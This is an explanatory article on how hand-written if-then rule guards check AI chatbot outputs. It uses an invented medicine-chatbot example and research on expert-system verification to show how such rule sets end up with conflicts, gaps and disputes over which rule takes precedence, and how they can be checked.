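# Gaps and Conflicts in Hand-Written Rule Guards Around AI Outputs

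## What a rule guard is and how it can fail

A generative model is a program that produces new content in response to a request. The language models behind chatbots and software agents produce text, such as an answer to a customer, a summary of a patient's notes, or a command for another program to carry out. Organisations that use these models often check the text before it reaches a person or another program. A rule guard is a check made of hand-written if-then rules that decide what happens to the model's output before it takes effect.

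A guard's position depends on how the output is used. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) describes an assistant for clinicians in which a filter scans the finished text for hazardous phrases, such as unauthorised dosage instructions, and replaces an unsafe text with an automated alert before the clinician sees it. When a model's output triggers an action, the guard checks the action before it is carried out. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, calls this arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". For example, if the model proposes a refund, a rule compares the amount with an authority limit, and the surrounding program issues the refund only if the rules allow it. A refusal goes back to the model with its reason, so that the model can propose something else. The catalogue supports the pattern with one demonstration run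 and does not measure how much it helps.

The output can also be a judgement. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe for software developers, a language model labels users' posts as safe, review or block. Fixed rules then check each post for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words, and can only make the verdict stricter. The model rated a post with a sales pitch and an email address as safe, and a rule changed the verdict to block. A post about a hiking trail triggered no rule, so the model's verdict of safe stood.

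Rules are appealing partly because anyone can look up why a draft failed. When a learned guard (a trained classifier or a second language model) judges the output, its verdict can't be traced to a specific rule.

### From text to verdict

A rule guard first turns the prose of an AI output into facts, because an if-then rule cannot test prose directly for a condition such as "dose above the limit". A fact is a named property with a fixed list of values. For example, "patient group" can be adult, child or unknown. The fact extractor reads the output and fills in the facts, and it can be anything from a text pattern to another language model. One combination of values for all the facts is called a case. Rules whose conditions match the case fire, and the guard returns a verdict, such as pass, block, refer or escalate.

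Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a guard of this kind for replies from mental-health chatbots. In a single call, a language model answers sixteen fixed questions about the user's message and the draft reply. The sixteenth is whether the reply contains 988 or 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers, and a text pattern overrides the model's answer to it. Four checks then run on the resulting facts. For example, one requires a crisis resource when the severity is "crisis", and another forbids the reply to give a dose for any medication it names. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled the content of the checks. Depending on which checks fire, a final fixed step sends the reply unchanged, adds a line referring the user to a professional, or replaces the reply with a fallback message. Lyu and colleagues ran the guard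 on stored conversations and do not consider it ready for real users.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats an output as a string of characters and a guard as a computable function that blocks or passes each string. A rule guard is such a function with a few more verdicts, and it works in two stages. The fact extractor maps infinitely many possible strings onto a finite table of cases, and the rules map each case to a verdict. The extractor has to discard some of the differences between strings, so two drafts that land in the same case get the same verdict however much they differ. A program can check every case in the table, and Lyu and colleagues used one to check all 393,216 valid combinations of their facts, but nobody can check every string. A guard can therefore mishandle replies even if its table is flawless.

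### A running example

In this invented example, a company's chatbot answers questions about an over-the-counter medicine, and a guard checks each draft reply using three facts. Nothing in the example is medical advice.

| Fact | Values |
|---|---|
| Dose stated | none, within limit, above limit |
| Patient group | adult, child, unknown |
| Warning symptom | yes, no |

Three values times three values times two make 18 cases. The company's staff have written five rules:

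- R1: if the dose is above the limit, block.
- R2: if there is a warning symptom, escalate.
- R3: if the dose is within the limit, the patient is an adult and there is no warning symptom, pass.
- R4: if the reply states no dose and there is no warning symptom, pass.
- R5: if the patient is a child and the reply states any dose, refer to a pharmacist.

The verdict "pass" sends the draft to the user, and "block" withholds it. "Refer" replaces the draft with a referral to a pharmacist, and "escalate" hands the conversation to a member of staff. The staff have not ranked the rules or chosen a verdict for when no rule fires.

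Suppose the draft tells an adult man whose only complaint is a headache that he may take one tablet now, which is within the limit. The extractor should record "within limit, adult, no". R3 then fires, and the draft goes out. If a draft only explains how to store the tablets, the extractor should record "none, unknown, no", and R4 passes the draft.

### Faults that a table of cases can show

Rule sets of this kind had the same trouble decades before language models. Expert systems, which many people in the 1980s saw as the future of artificial intelligence, were programs that reproduced a specialist's decisions using if-then rules. MYCIN, at Stanford, advised doctors on treating infections, and ONCOCIN, which grew out of it, advised the university's cancer clinic on chemotherapy. ONCOCIN's rules came from treatment protocols. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues report in *An Expert System for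 Oncology Protocol Management* that these protocols often ran to 40 to 60 pages each, and that a major cancer centre might use 30 to 60 of them. No protocol could answer every problem that might come up in treatment, so rules written from one would have the same gaps.

More gaps and contradictions appear when a programmer turns an expert's knowledge into rules. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (1982), Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe pointed out that the expert's knowledge may be incomplete, inconsistent or partly mistaken to begin with. The expert and the programmer may then misunderstand each other without noticing, and somebody may mistype a rule. The same problems can arise when a pharmacist and a software engineer write a guard together. Suwa and colleagues thought that even hundreds of test runs could rarely guarantee a rule set without faults, so they wrote a program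 to search ONCOCIN's rules for faults directly.

Their definitions carry over to guards almost unchanged. The right-hand column gives an edit to the running example that would cause each fault.

| Fault | Definition | An edit that would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Two rules fire in the same case and give different verdicts | Adding "above limit, adult, no symptom: pass", which contradicts R1 |
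| Redundant rule | Two rules fire in the same cases and give the same verdict | Entering R1 a second time in other words |
| Subsumed rule | A rule gives the same verdict as a broader rule but adds conditions, so the broader rule fires whenever it does | Adding "above limit, adult: block", which R1 already covers |
| Gap, or uncovered case | A case needs a verdict and no rule fires | Deleting R4, the only rule for three of the cases |

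A case that no rule covers is a gap only if it needs a verdict. Some combinations of values never occur, such as Suwa and colleagues' example of a pregnant male patient, so they need no rule.

They hold that, among overlapping rules, only a conflict is certain to be an error. A duplicate of R1 does no harm at first, but it can lead to a conflict months later, when a colleague changes one copy from block to escalate and overlooks the other. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, use the word anomaly for patterns like these, which strongly suggest an error in the rules. Besides redundancy, their survey covers ambivalence (contradictory conclusions), deficiency (missing knowledge) and circularity (rules that feed each other's conditions in a loop). Circularity cannot arise among R1 to R5, because none of these rules tests what another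 concludes.

### Wrong rules and unlisted situations

A guard can fail because a rule is missing, which leaves a case with no verdict, or because a rule is wrong, which gives a verdict that the people responsible for the guard would reject if they saw it. A program can find missing rules by searching the table for cases with no verdict. A wrong rule looks exactly like a right one, so someone who knows what the guard is for has to read it.

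Lyu and colleagues ran into this with their crisis check, whose wording covered harm to self. While the two clinicians were rating conversations, one item raised the question of whether that included self-injury without suicidal intent. One of the clinicians decided in writing that it did, and the team added the trigger. When they applied the revised rule to facts they had already extracted, 5 of 294 conversations changed from pass to block. The old rule had returned a definite verdict for all five, so a search for uncovered cases would not have found them.

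A guard can also reach a wrong verdict by applying a sound rule to a wrong fact. If the draft concerns a child but the extractor records an adult, R3 gives the wrong verdict even though it works as its writers intended. The guard built by Lyu and colleagues lists the facts and rules behind each verdict, so that a developer can send a wrong fact back to the extractor and a wrong rule back to the clinicians. The list cannot show whether the facts are true, so somebody still has to compare them with the conversation.

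A guard can have correct facts and rules that faithfully implement its policy, and still fail because the policy is inadequate. Amer and colleagues prove that a guard can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, blocking all forbidden strings and only those, but they note that this does not establish that the policy captures safety. A dangerous instruction that uses none of the banned phrases would still get through.

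A table of the 18 cases cannot show failures caused by an unlisted situation, which differs from others in a way that none of the facts records. Suppose the man with the headache had taken a cold remedy with the same active ingredient an hour earlier. The extractor still correctly records "within limit, adult, no", and R3 still passes the draft. The table shows no gap because a rule covers the case and has fired.

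Questions about real medicines suggest that such situations are common. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, collected 230 consumer-style questions about two painkillers, acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen, most of them from the discussion site Reddit. They classified 50 as mainly about using several medicines, 31 as mainly about the time between doses and 13 as mainly about the total taken over 24 hours. These 94 questions, 41% of the sample, mainly concern something the running example has no fact for. The sample does not show how often people ask each kind of question, so the 41% does not estimate the share a real chatbot would receive.

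A rule that a dose must be "within limit" has to specify which limit. The American label for Extra Strength Tylenol (paracetamol) sets a maximum single dose, a waiting time between doses and a maximum daily total of less than four full doses. In one failure described by Kousar and colleagues, the language model GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. It had compared the total with a daily maximum of 4,000 mg and ignored the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. A guard that checked only that daily maximum would have recorded the reply as within the limit.

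Covering an unlisted situation requires a new fact, which multiplies the number of cases in the table. In the running example, adding "time since last dose: long enough, too short, unknown" triples the table to 54 cases. Adding another three-valued fact, about other products with the same ingredient, brings it to 162. Somebody must first think of the situation, then provide an extractor that can read the new fact and a verdict for every added case.

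### A fixed form and free text

The builders of expert systems also faced unlisted situations, but they mostly avoided having to interpret free text because their programs usually took inputs from a fixed form. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from 1978, the program prints numbered questions and tables, and the doctor fills them in. One help message reads "expected responses are: YES NO", and the doctor can type UNK for an unknown answer or two question marks for a list of every answer the program recognises. In that consultation, the program had to do little more to interpret the doctor's typing than correct "MAEL" to "MALE" and accept "7.2 hours" where it had asked for days. For ONCOCIN, Shortliffe and colleagues chose a terminal program through which doctors entered data directly, and they listed avoiding "the complexities of natural language understanding"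 as an advantage.

The form also kept a doctor involved, who could know things about the patient that the form did not include. If the doctor saw that ONCOCIN's advice ignored something about the patient, they could change the recommendation. With a public chatbot, there is often no one to check the guard's decision before it affects the user.

A generative model writes free text, so it can state a dose as "1,000 mg", "two of the strong ones", "the same again at bedtime" or "double what you took this morning". The guard has to extract the amount from each of these. One reply can also give doses for two different people when the guard can only record one dose.

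As a baseline for their benchmark, Kousar and colleagues wrote a simple checker that used text patterns to extract the medicine, dose and timing from each question, then applied fixed rules from the official labels. Although the dosing rules were explicit and public, the checker could process only 38 of the 230 questions, and it answered 13 of those 38 correctly. It read consumers' questions rather than model outputs, and a language model would extract these details better than text patterns, though it would make errors of its own.

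## Finding rules that conflict and deciding which one applies

Even if the fact extractor makes no mistakes and every draft lands in the right case, the guard can still fail when two rules fire and give different verdicts. Each of the five rules in the running example looks sensible on its own, but in 5 of the 18 cases, two or three of them fire and give conflicting verdicts.

### Comparing rules two at a time

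The basic check first groups rules that decide the same thing, since a rule about a drug's dose cannot contradict a rule about the date of a blood test. Within each group, it checks whether the conditions of each pair of rules can both hold in the same case. If they can, the rules conflict when their verdicts differ, while identical verdicts suggest that one rule is redundant or subsumed.

Two rules can fire together if, for every fact, they allow at least one value in common. A rule that does not mention a fact allows all of its values. The number of cases two rules share is the number of common values for each fact, multiplied together. R1 allows one dose value (above limit), all three patient groups and both answers on the warning symptom. R2 allows all three dose values, all three groups and only the answer "yes". They have one dose value, three groups and one answer in common, so they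 share 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 cases. R1 blocks and R2 escalates, so all three cases are conflicts.

This works for rules that join their conditions with "and". COVER, a rule checker by Preece and colleagues, first splits a rule containing "or" into several rules with the same conclusion. For numerical conditions, the checker compares ranges, and it matters whether a range includes its end points. Suwa and colleagues show an ONCOCIN rule that applies to white blood cell counts from 1.5 thousand up to, but not including, 2.0 thousand. A rule starting at exactly 2.0 thousand would not overlap with it.

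The five rules in the running example form ten pairs. In seven of these pairs, the two rules can never fire together. R3 and R5, for instance, require different patient groups. The other three pairs all conflict.

| Pair | Verdicts | Shared cases |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | block, escalate | Above limit, warning symptom, any patient group (3 cases) |
| R1 and R5 | block, refer | Above limit, child, with or without a symptom (2 cases) |
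| R2 and R5 | escalate, refer | Child, warning symptom, dose within or above limit (2 cases) |

The case of a child with a warning symptom and a dose above the limit appears in all three rows, so the seven entries cover only five different cases.

A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each rule can be paired with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. There are 10 pairs for 5 rules, 1,225 for 50 and 162,165 for 570. A person who spent a minute on each pair would need about 20 hours to check 50 rules, while a program can check them almost instantly.

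Grouping greatly reduces the number of pairs when the rules set many different parameters, as ONCOCIN's did. It helps a rule guard much less because all of the guard's rules set the same parameter, the verdict. Preece and colleagues had two similar rule bases, with about 150 and 500 rules, and in each, more than 90% of the rules set the same parameter.

Rule checkers also differ in what they count as a conflict, so a report of no conflicts means little until the reader knows the checker's definition. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) describes CHECK, a program for Lockheed's expert systems that looked for conflicting, redundant, subsumed, missing and circular rules. According to Preece and colleagues, CHECK counted two rules as conflicting only if their conditions were logically identical. It would therefore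 accept "if P and Q, then R" alongside "if Q, then not R", although both fire whenever P and Q hold. By that definition the running example has no conflicts, since R1, R2 and R5 have different conditions.

### The ONCOCIN table

The program that checked ONCOCIN's rules used tables instead of comparing the rules' conditions directly. For each group of rules, it collected the facts that the rules tested, listed every combination of their values, and recorded which rules fired for each. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe printed one such table in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*. It came from a case where someone had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the change had introduced errors.

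The rules in the table set the dose of cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug, in the drug combination CVP. They test whether the patient's blood counts call for a lower dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether this is the first cycle after significant radiation. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations. Doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface.

| Combination | Lower dose called for? | First cycle? | First cycle after radiation? | Rules and doses | Finding |
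|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | no | yes | yes | 80: 250; 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | none |
| C2 | yes | yes | yes | 667 and 67: 250, reduced for the blood counts | redundant |
| C3 | no | yes | no | 76 (default) | none |
| C4 | yes | yes | no | no rule | missing |
| C5 | no | no | yes | 82: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is smaller; 76 (default) | none |
| C6 | yes | no | yes | 600: same dose as rule 82; 69: that dose, reduced for the blood counts | conflict |
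| C7 | no | no | no | 76 (default) | none |
| C8 | yes | no | no | no rule | missing |

Rules 600 and 69 conflict in C6, because only rule 69 reduces the dose for the blood counts. ONCOCIN stopped trying rules once one had set the dose, so its recommendation would have depended on which of the two it tried first. Rule 600 looks like the faulty one, because it gives the dose that rule 82 gives to patients with normal counts. This is only a guess from the table, and an oncologist would have to confirm it.

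Rules 667 and 67 give the same dose in C2, so they are redundant. In C1, rules 80 and 76 both match and give different doses, but the checker did not report a conflict. Every ONCOCIN rule was classified as initial, normal or default, and the system tried the classes in that order. Rule 76 was a default and applied only if every normal rule failed, so it could never apply when rule 80 did. The checker could account for this because the classification was stored with each rule. Rules 600 and 69 were both normal, and nothing in the rule base ranked one above the other.

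Suwa and colleagues report that when the checker found conflicting or redundant rules during ONCOCIN's development, the cause was usually an incorrect context. The context is the part of a rule that names the drugs or treatments it applies to. A rule with the wrong context was placed in the wrong table, where it conflicted with unrelated rules. In such cases the right repair is to correct the context, because ranking the two rules would only hide the mistake.

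### Conflicts through chains of rules

R1 to R5 lead directly from facts to a verdict, but in many rule sets, some rules produce intermediate conclusions that other rules use as conditions. Suppose the company's staff replace R3 with two rules. The first marks a reply as "routine" if the dose is within the limit and the patient is an adult, and the second passes every routine reply.

The new passing rule tests only "routine", and R2 tests only the warning symptom. Nothing in those two conditions prevents both rules from firing, so a pairwise comparison reports a conflict. The conflict is real because the staff dropped R3's condition that there be no symptom. An adult with a warning symptom and a dose within the limit now gets both "pass" and "escalate". If the staff had put that condition into the rule for "routine", the two rules could never fire together, but the comparison would still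 have reported a conflict. To tell these cases apart, a checker has to trace "routine" back to the facts behind it.

*Knowledge-Base Reduction* (Ginsberg, 1988) describes KB-Reducer, a program that does this. For every conclusion, it builds a label listing the smallest combinations of inputs that lead to it. In the altered example, the label for "pass" contains the combinations "within limit, adult", which comes through "routine", and "no dose, no symptom", which comes from R4. The label for "escalate" contains only "symptom".

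KB-Reducer builds the labels from the bottom up. It starts with rules that test only inputs, then moves to rules that test the conclusions of those rules, and so on. Rules that feed each other in a loop have no bottom level, so the program can detect the loop but cannot check those rules for conflicts.

The program then compares the labels of conclusions that exclude each other. If a combination in one label contains a combination in the other, the program reports a contradiction. If neither contains the other but both could hold at once, it reports a potential contradiction, as with "within limit, adult" and "symptom". "No dose, no symptom" and "symptom" cannot both hold, so the program reports nothing for R4.

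The computation this method needs depends on how many combinations the labels contain. Each input can be true, false or absent in a combination, so n inputs allow up to 3<sup>n</sup> combinations. For 25 inputs that is about 847 billion. A rule set would reach this worst case only if its rules distinguished all those combinations, and nobody writes such a rule set by hand. KB-Reducer took 10 hours on a 1980s workstation to check a set of 570 rules, and it generated 35,000 combinations.

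Later use supported Ginsberg's view that the worst case would be rare. Preece reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that Boeing ran a later version of the tool on seven of its expert systems and never met the worst case. The tool still needed a lot of computation, and its developers thought that checking a rule base incrementally would make it more practical. Preece also recommends correcting problems between pairs of rules before checking chains, because one duplicated rule produces a separate report for every chain that passes through it.

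Some conflicts are very hard to see without this kind of tracing. In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal describe one that COVER found in DISPLAN, a system for planning patients' care in the British health service. One rule set "going home" to "no" for homeless patients. Another set every category of home assessment to "irrelevant" for the same patients. By default, the list of those categories included "going home", so a homeless patient's "going home" received both values. Someone reading the two rules without the list would have had no reason to suspect a conflict.

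### Values that exclude each other

A checker has only the rules and other information people give it, so someone has to declare which values are incompatible. EVA, a later Lockheed checker that Preece describes, had two conflict checks. The basic check could detect that the rules might conclude both "male" and "not male". The extended check could detect that they might conclude both "male" and "pregnant", but only if someone had declared the two incompatible.

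In the running example, the guard returns a single verdict, so any two different verdicts exclude each other without anyone having to declare it. If the rules instead name actions, such as "withhold the draft", "alert a member of staff" and "add a warning to the draft", somebody has to tell the checker which actions can go together. The guard can withhold a draft and alert someone about it, but it cannot usefully add a warning to a draft that nobody will receive.

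Declarations about inputs stop the checker from reporting conflicts in cases that cannot occur, and they expose rules that can never fire. Preece and Shinghal found such a rule in a NASA fault-diagnosis system. It required one component to be off and another to be on, and COVER had a declaration that this combination was impossible. The rule had "off" by mistake where it should have had "on". Experts don't have to think of every declaration in advance. Preece and colleagues note that one round of checking often reveals the need for more.

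Sometimes changing the facts is better than declaring a constraint. After ONCOCIN's checker proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, Suwa and colleagues realized from the discussion that several yes-or-no parameters made more sense as values of one parameter. The running example uses a single fact for the patient group for the same reason. With separate yes-or-no facts for "adult" and "child", the table would include patients who are both. For such a patient, with a dose within the limit and no symptom, R3 would pass the reply and R5 would refer it.

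Constraints need more care in a guard than they did in a medical expert system, because they are safe only if they hold for everything the extractor can return. No patient is both an adult and a child, but a reply can discuss a mother and her young son, and an extractor that records "adult" and "child" as separate facts might mark both as true. If someone had declared that combination impossible, the checker would skip a case that could occur.

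### Choosing which rule applies

Once the staff know about a conflict, they can rewrite the rules to remove the overlap, or they can adopt a policy for which rule takes precedence. The choice of policy can reverse the outcome. Microsoft's *Conditional Policies*, a tutorial on controlling software agents, describes a security team that forbids agents to send email and a support team that allows its own agent to do so. The support agent's email is forbidden if any denial overrides permissions, and allowed if any permission overrides denials. It is also allowed if the more specific rule takes precedence, since the support team's rule covers fewer agents. Both rules have priority 90, so ranking them by priority number produces a tie, and the email is forbidden only because the security team's rule comes first in the list.

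To compare policies on the running example, suppose the company's pharmacist decides what should happen in each of the five conflicting cases. Whenever there is a warning symptom, a member of staff should take over. If a child's dose is above the limit and there is no warning symptom, the guard should refer, because a referral keeps the parent from seeing the excessive dose and gives them someone to ask.

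In the table below, "first match" checks the rules in order from R1 to R5, and "most specific" means the rule with the most conditions. From most to least restrictive, the verdicts are block, escalate, refer and pass. The explicit priorities put R2 first, then R5, then R1.

| Case | First match | Most specific rule | Most restrictive verdict | Explicit priority | Pharmacist's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
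| Above limit, adult, symptom | block | tie | block | escalate | escalate |
| Above limit, unknown, symptom | block | tie | block | escalate | escalate |
| Above limit, child, symptom | block | refer | block | escalate | escalate |
| Above limit, child, no symptom | block | refer | block | refer | refer |
| Within limit, child, symptom | escalate | refer | escalate | escalate | escalate |

The first three policies each agree with the pharmacist in only one case. Explicit priority agrees in all five, but only because the ranking was chosen to fit the pharmacist's decisions. The comparison shows how often a guard can be wrong when its developers choose a policy without checking the cases it will decide. It does not show that priority numbers are better than list order, because first match would also agree in all five cases if the rules were listed in the order R2, R5, R1.

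Under **first match** with R1 at the top, the guard blocks any draft that states an excessive dose, even if the user has a warning symptom. For example, the user's face may be swelling, and the draft may tell them to seek urgent help but also give too high a dose for their headache. The guard then withholds the whole draft, including the urgent advice, and no staff member hears about the user.

First match also makes rules hard to read on their own. DMN, a standard for decision tables, includes it as one of several policies. According to the description Red Hat used when adding these policies to its rule engine, Drools, first-match tables are common but "not considered good practice" because their meaning depends on the order of the rules. DMN's default policy forbids any overlap between rules.

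DMS1, a fault-diagnosis system at Bell Canada, relied on the order of its rules to resolve a conflict. Preece and Shinghal print two of its rules for choosing which circuit cards to replace. The first applies when four particular warning lamps are lit, and the second when three of those four are lit, so both match when all four are lit. At one of the two terminals involved, the first rule recommends replacing the cards for both A and B, and the second only the card for A. The system gave the right advice because it tried rules in the order they were written, and its designer had put the more specific rule first. If the second rule had come first, a technician facing four lit lamps would have left the B card in place.

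Nothing in the rule base recorded that the order mattered, so COVER reported the second rule as subsuming the first. ONCOCIN's rules 76 and 80 overlapped similarly, but rule 76 included the word "default", which both the checker and a human reader could find. Preece and Shinghal suggest adding "and the fourth lamp is not lit" to the second DMS1 rule, which would make the order irrelevant. The original version stayed in Bell Canada's system because the change would have made the rules more complex. That is a reasonable choice for one pair, but the next person to edit the file gets no warning that the order matters. Preece and colleagues argue that a checker should report such overlaps even when they are intentional, since the rules may later run on a system that orders them differently.

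Applying the **most specific rule** suits the DMS1 pair, where one rule's conditions include all of the other's, but no conflicting pair in the running example is like that. R5 takes precedence in three of the cases only because it has two conditions, a child and a stated dose, while R1 and R2 have one each. As a result, a child with a warning symptom is referred to a pharmacist when a member of staff should have taken over. The policy also cannot decide between R1 and R2, since they have the same number of conditions.

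Current products often use "specific" in another sense, to mean that a rule covers a smaller part of an organisation. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* puts a rule for one project ahead of a rule for a group of projects. This resolves conflicts between different teams' rules, but not conflicts among R1, R2 and R5, which the same staff wrote for the same chatbot.

**Most restrictive verdict.** If a guard can only allow or deny, denying is clearly stricter, and letting denials win is the cautious choice. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for controlling agents, describes this approach as the safest of its four conflict policies, although by default it lets the highest priority number win. With four verdicts, it is less clear which is strictest, because blocking keeps the most text from the user but also keeps the user from getting help. In the running example,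 this policy suppresses the urgent advice in the same three cases as first match.

Other guards with more than two verdicts have the same difficulty. In a policy format for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building software agents, a rule can allow an action, deny it or "steer" the model with guidance. The program checks denials first and stops at the first match, so if a deny rule and a steer rule both match, the model never receives the guidance. A denial can include a message, but whoever writes the deny rule would have to repeat the guidance there. In Temporal's recipe for moderating posts, a matching hard rule changes "review" to "block". If a company adds the human review step that Temporal suggests, a post with a banned word skips it, even if the language model's verdict was "review".

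**Explicit priority.** Priority numbers let the staff carry out the pharmacist's decisions, and a reader can see them without knowing how the program orders its rules. But a number does not record the reason for it. Someone adding a sixth rule a year later has to work out which existing rules it overlaps with before choosing its number. If they pick a number already in use, the result may depend on list order again, as it did with Microsoft's two rules at 90.

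Priority numbers can also undermine other protections. Microsoft's specification lets policies in a subfolder add to those in the folder above, but forbids them from overriding a denial set at a higher level. The merging steps enforce this by comparing rules with the same name. If these steps are the only check, an "allow" rule with a new name and a higher priority number would still come before the denial and override it.

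No one policy is best for every guard. Microsoft advises readers that no strategy is universally right, and the *CLIPS User's Guide*, a manual for an older expert-system language, says the same of the seven strategies CLIPS offers. The staff can list the conflicting cases, have the pharmacist decide each one, and then write a policy that produces those decisions. Some current products help with the listing. When somebody edits a rule in SecureAuth's *Access Policies*, a preview lists the overlapping rules with the opposite effect.

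### Splitting one verdict into two decisions

Every precedence policy discards the losing verdicts, even when the guard could carry out more than one. R1 is meant to keep an excessive dose from the user, and R2 to bring in a member of staff. A guard can do both, but if R2 takes precedence and "escalate" alerts staff while still sending the draft, the user still sees the excessive dose.

The staff can avoid this by having the guard decide separately whether to send the draft and who should take over. All three rules then withhold the draft, but R2 also calls a member of staff and R5 also refers the user to a pharmacist. R1 no longer conflicts with either of them. R2 and R5 still conflict about who should take over when a child has a warning symptom, whether the dose is within or above the limit. That leaves two conflicting cases instead of five, and the pharmacist has already decided that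 the staff should take over in both.

The change leaves a gap when a draft for an adult states an excessive dose and there is no symptom. The guard withholds the draft, but R1 doesn't specify who takes over, and no other rule does either.

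## Finding missing rules and choosing a default

Splitting the verdict in two removes three conflicting cases but opens a gap, and the original five rules already had another. Comparing rules in pairs will not find gaps, because the problem is a missing rule. The simplest way to look for one is to list every case and mark those in which no rule fires.

### Listing every case

In the running example, R2 fires in all nine cases with a warning symptom. This table shows which rules fire in the nine cases without one.

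| Dose stated | Adult | Child | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | R4 | R4 | R4 |
| Within limit | R3 | R5 | **no rule** |
| Above limit | R1 | R1, R5 | R1 |

Only one of the 18 cases has no verdict. In that case, the draft states a dose within the limit, the patient group is unknown and there is no warning symptom. This can easily happen, for example when a user asks what to take for a fever without saying who has it, and the draft gives the adult dose. R3 requires an adult and R5 requires a child, so neither fires.

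A faster check would have pointed towards this gap. Preece and colleagues describe a search for missing values, meaning values that a fact can take but that appear in no rule. In their example, one rule gives small items a low cost, another gives large items a high cost, and no rule covers medium ones. The search time grows only in proportion to the number of rules. In the running example, the search would find only "unknown". This wouldn't identify the exact gap, because R1, R2 and R4 accept any patient group and so five of the six cases with an unknown patient do have a verdict. The search can also easily miss a gap. If the staff had written R1 as three rules, one for each patient group, "unknown" would appear in a rule and the search would find nothing.

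When ONCOCIN's checker found a missing rule, it could draft one. For combination C4 in the cytoxan table, it printed a rule in English with all the conditions filled in and the dose left blank. Suwa and colleagues left the dose for the expert to fill in because the other rules don't determine the right one.

### How the table grows

Each three-valued fact triples the number of cases in the table, so ten facts make 59,049 cases and twenty make about 3.5 billion. A program that tests a million cases a second would need about an hour for twenty facts and six and a half years for thirty.

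Some of this growth is avoidable, because a table needs separate rows only for values that the rules treat differently. ONCOCIN recorded the chemotherapy cycle as a whole number, which could have made the table endless. The rules in the cytoxan table mentioned no cycle number except 1, so the program used two values, "1" and "other". The running example similarly records the dose as within or above the limit instead of in milligrams.

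Grouping values helps much less when there are many facts. Preece and colleagues mention a set of only 144 rules that used 49 parameters with three values each. That makes about 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> combinations, far too many for any computer to list.

### Why gaps are harder to find than conflicts

A program can tell whether two rules can fire together just by comparing their values fact by fact, but it has to consider all the rules at once to find a gap.

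R1 fires in 6 cases, R2 in 9, R3 in 1, R4 in 3 and R5 in 4. These add up to 23, more than the 18 cases in the table, because some cases trigger two or three rules. Subtracting the seven cases shared by pairs of rules gives 16, and adding back the one case shared by three rules gives 17, so one case is uncovered. This count is easy with five rules, but it may require examining every possible group of rules, and 50 rules form about 10<sup>15</sup> groups.

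If no two rules overlap, adding up the cases each rule covers is enough to check for gaps. A rule set that follows DMN's default policy of no overlaps is therefore easy to check, provided its facts have fixed lists of values. However, rewriting a rule set to remove overlaps can greatly increase the number of rules.

Logicians know the problem of checking whether rules cover every case in another form, as checking whether a propositional formula is a tautology. A propositional formula combines true-or-false statements using "and", "or" and "not", and it is a tautology if it is true whichever of its statements are true. One example is "(A and B) or (A and not B) or (not A)". Each bracket can serve as the condition of a rule, so the first rule fires if A and B are both true, the second if A is true and B is false, and the third if A is false. These three rules cover every case because the formula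 is a tautology. Any formula made of such brackets joined by "or" can be translated into rules in the same way, so a method that could quickly check coverage for every rule set could also quickly recognise all tautologies of this form.

Recognising them is coNP-complete, and so is checking coverage. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof. Here the proof is a single uncovered case, which anyone can confirm by trying each rule on it. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. No known method solves such problems quickly in every instance, but many rule sets are still easy to check, and the methods below exploit that.

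### Searching with a solver

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, and gives an example if they can. To look for a gap, a checker asks the solver whether the conditions of all the rules can be false together. For the running example, the reasoning could go like this:

- R1 does not fire, so the dose is not above the limit.
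- R2 does not fire, so there is no warning symptom.
- R4 does not fire even though there is no symptom, so the reply must state a dose, and that dose is within the limit.
- R3 does not fire, so the patient is not an adult.
- R5 does not fire even though the reply states a dose, so the patient is not a child.

Only "unknown" is left, and the solver returns the gap. The first step alone eliminated six cases. On harder rule sets, the solver also has to try values and backtrack when one fails, which still takes exponential time in the worst case.

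If the staff add a rule for the uncovered case, the conditions can no longer all be false, and the solver's failure to find an example proves that there is no gap. *ATA* (2025), a design for software agents that apply written terms and conditions, uses the same method to prove that the terms cover a person called Alice. The solver shows that "the terms do not cover Alice" leads to a contradiction. Z3, the solver it cites, can also list the statements that the proof needed. In a coverage check, the staff could use this list to see which rules they cannot delete without looking for gaps again.

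Solvers can work with numbers directly, so nobody has to divide doses or ages into ranges first. *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT* (2019) proposes translating the rules of programs that advise doctors into formulas for a solver, so that the rule writers can find inconsistencies before the programs are used.

A solver can miss a gap in the rules if they are entered as ordinary if-then statements, because such a statement allows anything when its condition is false. Given R1 to R5 in this form, the solver will report that the uncovered case could have the verdict "pass", since none of the five statements rules it out. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (Lim, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) deals with this problem in L4, a language for writing legal rules. For each conclusion, its method adds a statement that the conclusion holds only if the conditions of at least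 one rule leading to it hold. With these additions, all four verdicts are false in the uncovered case, which exposes the gap.

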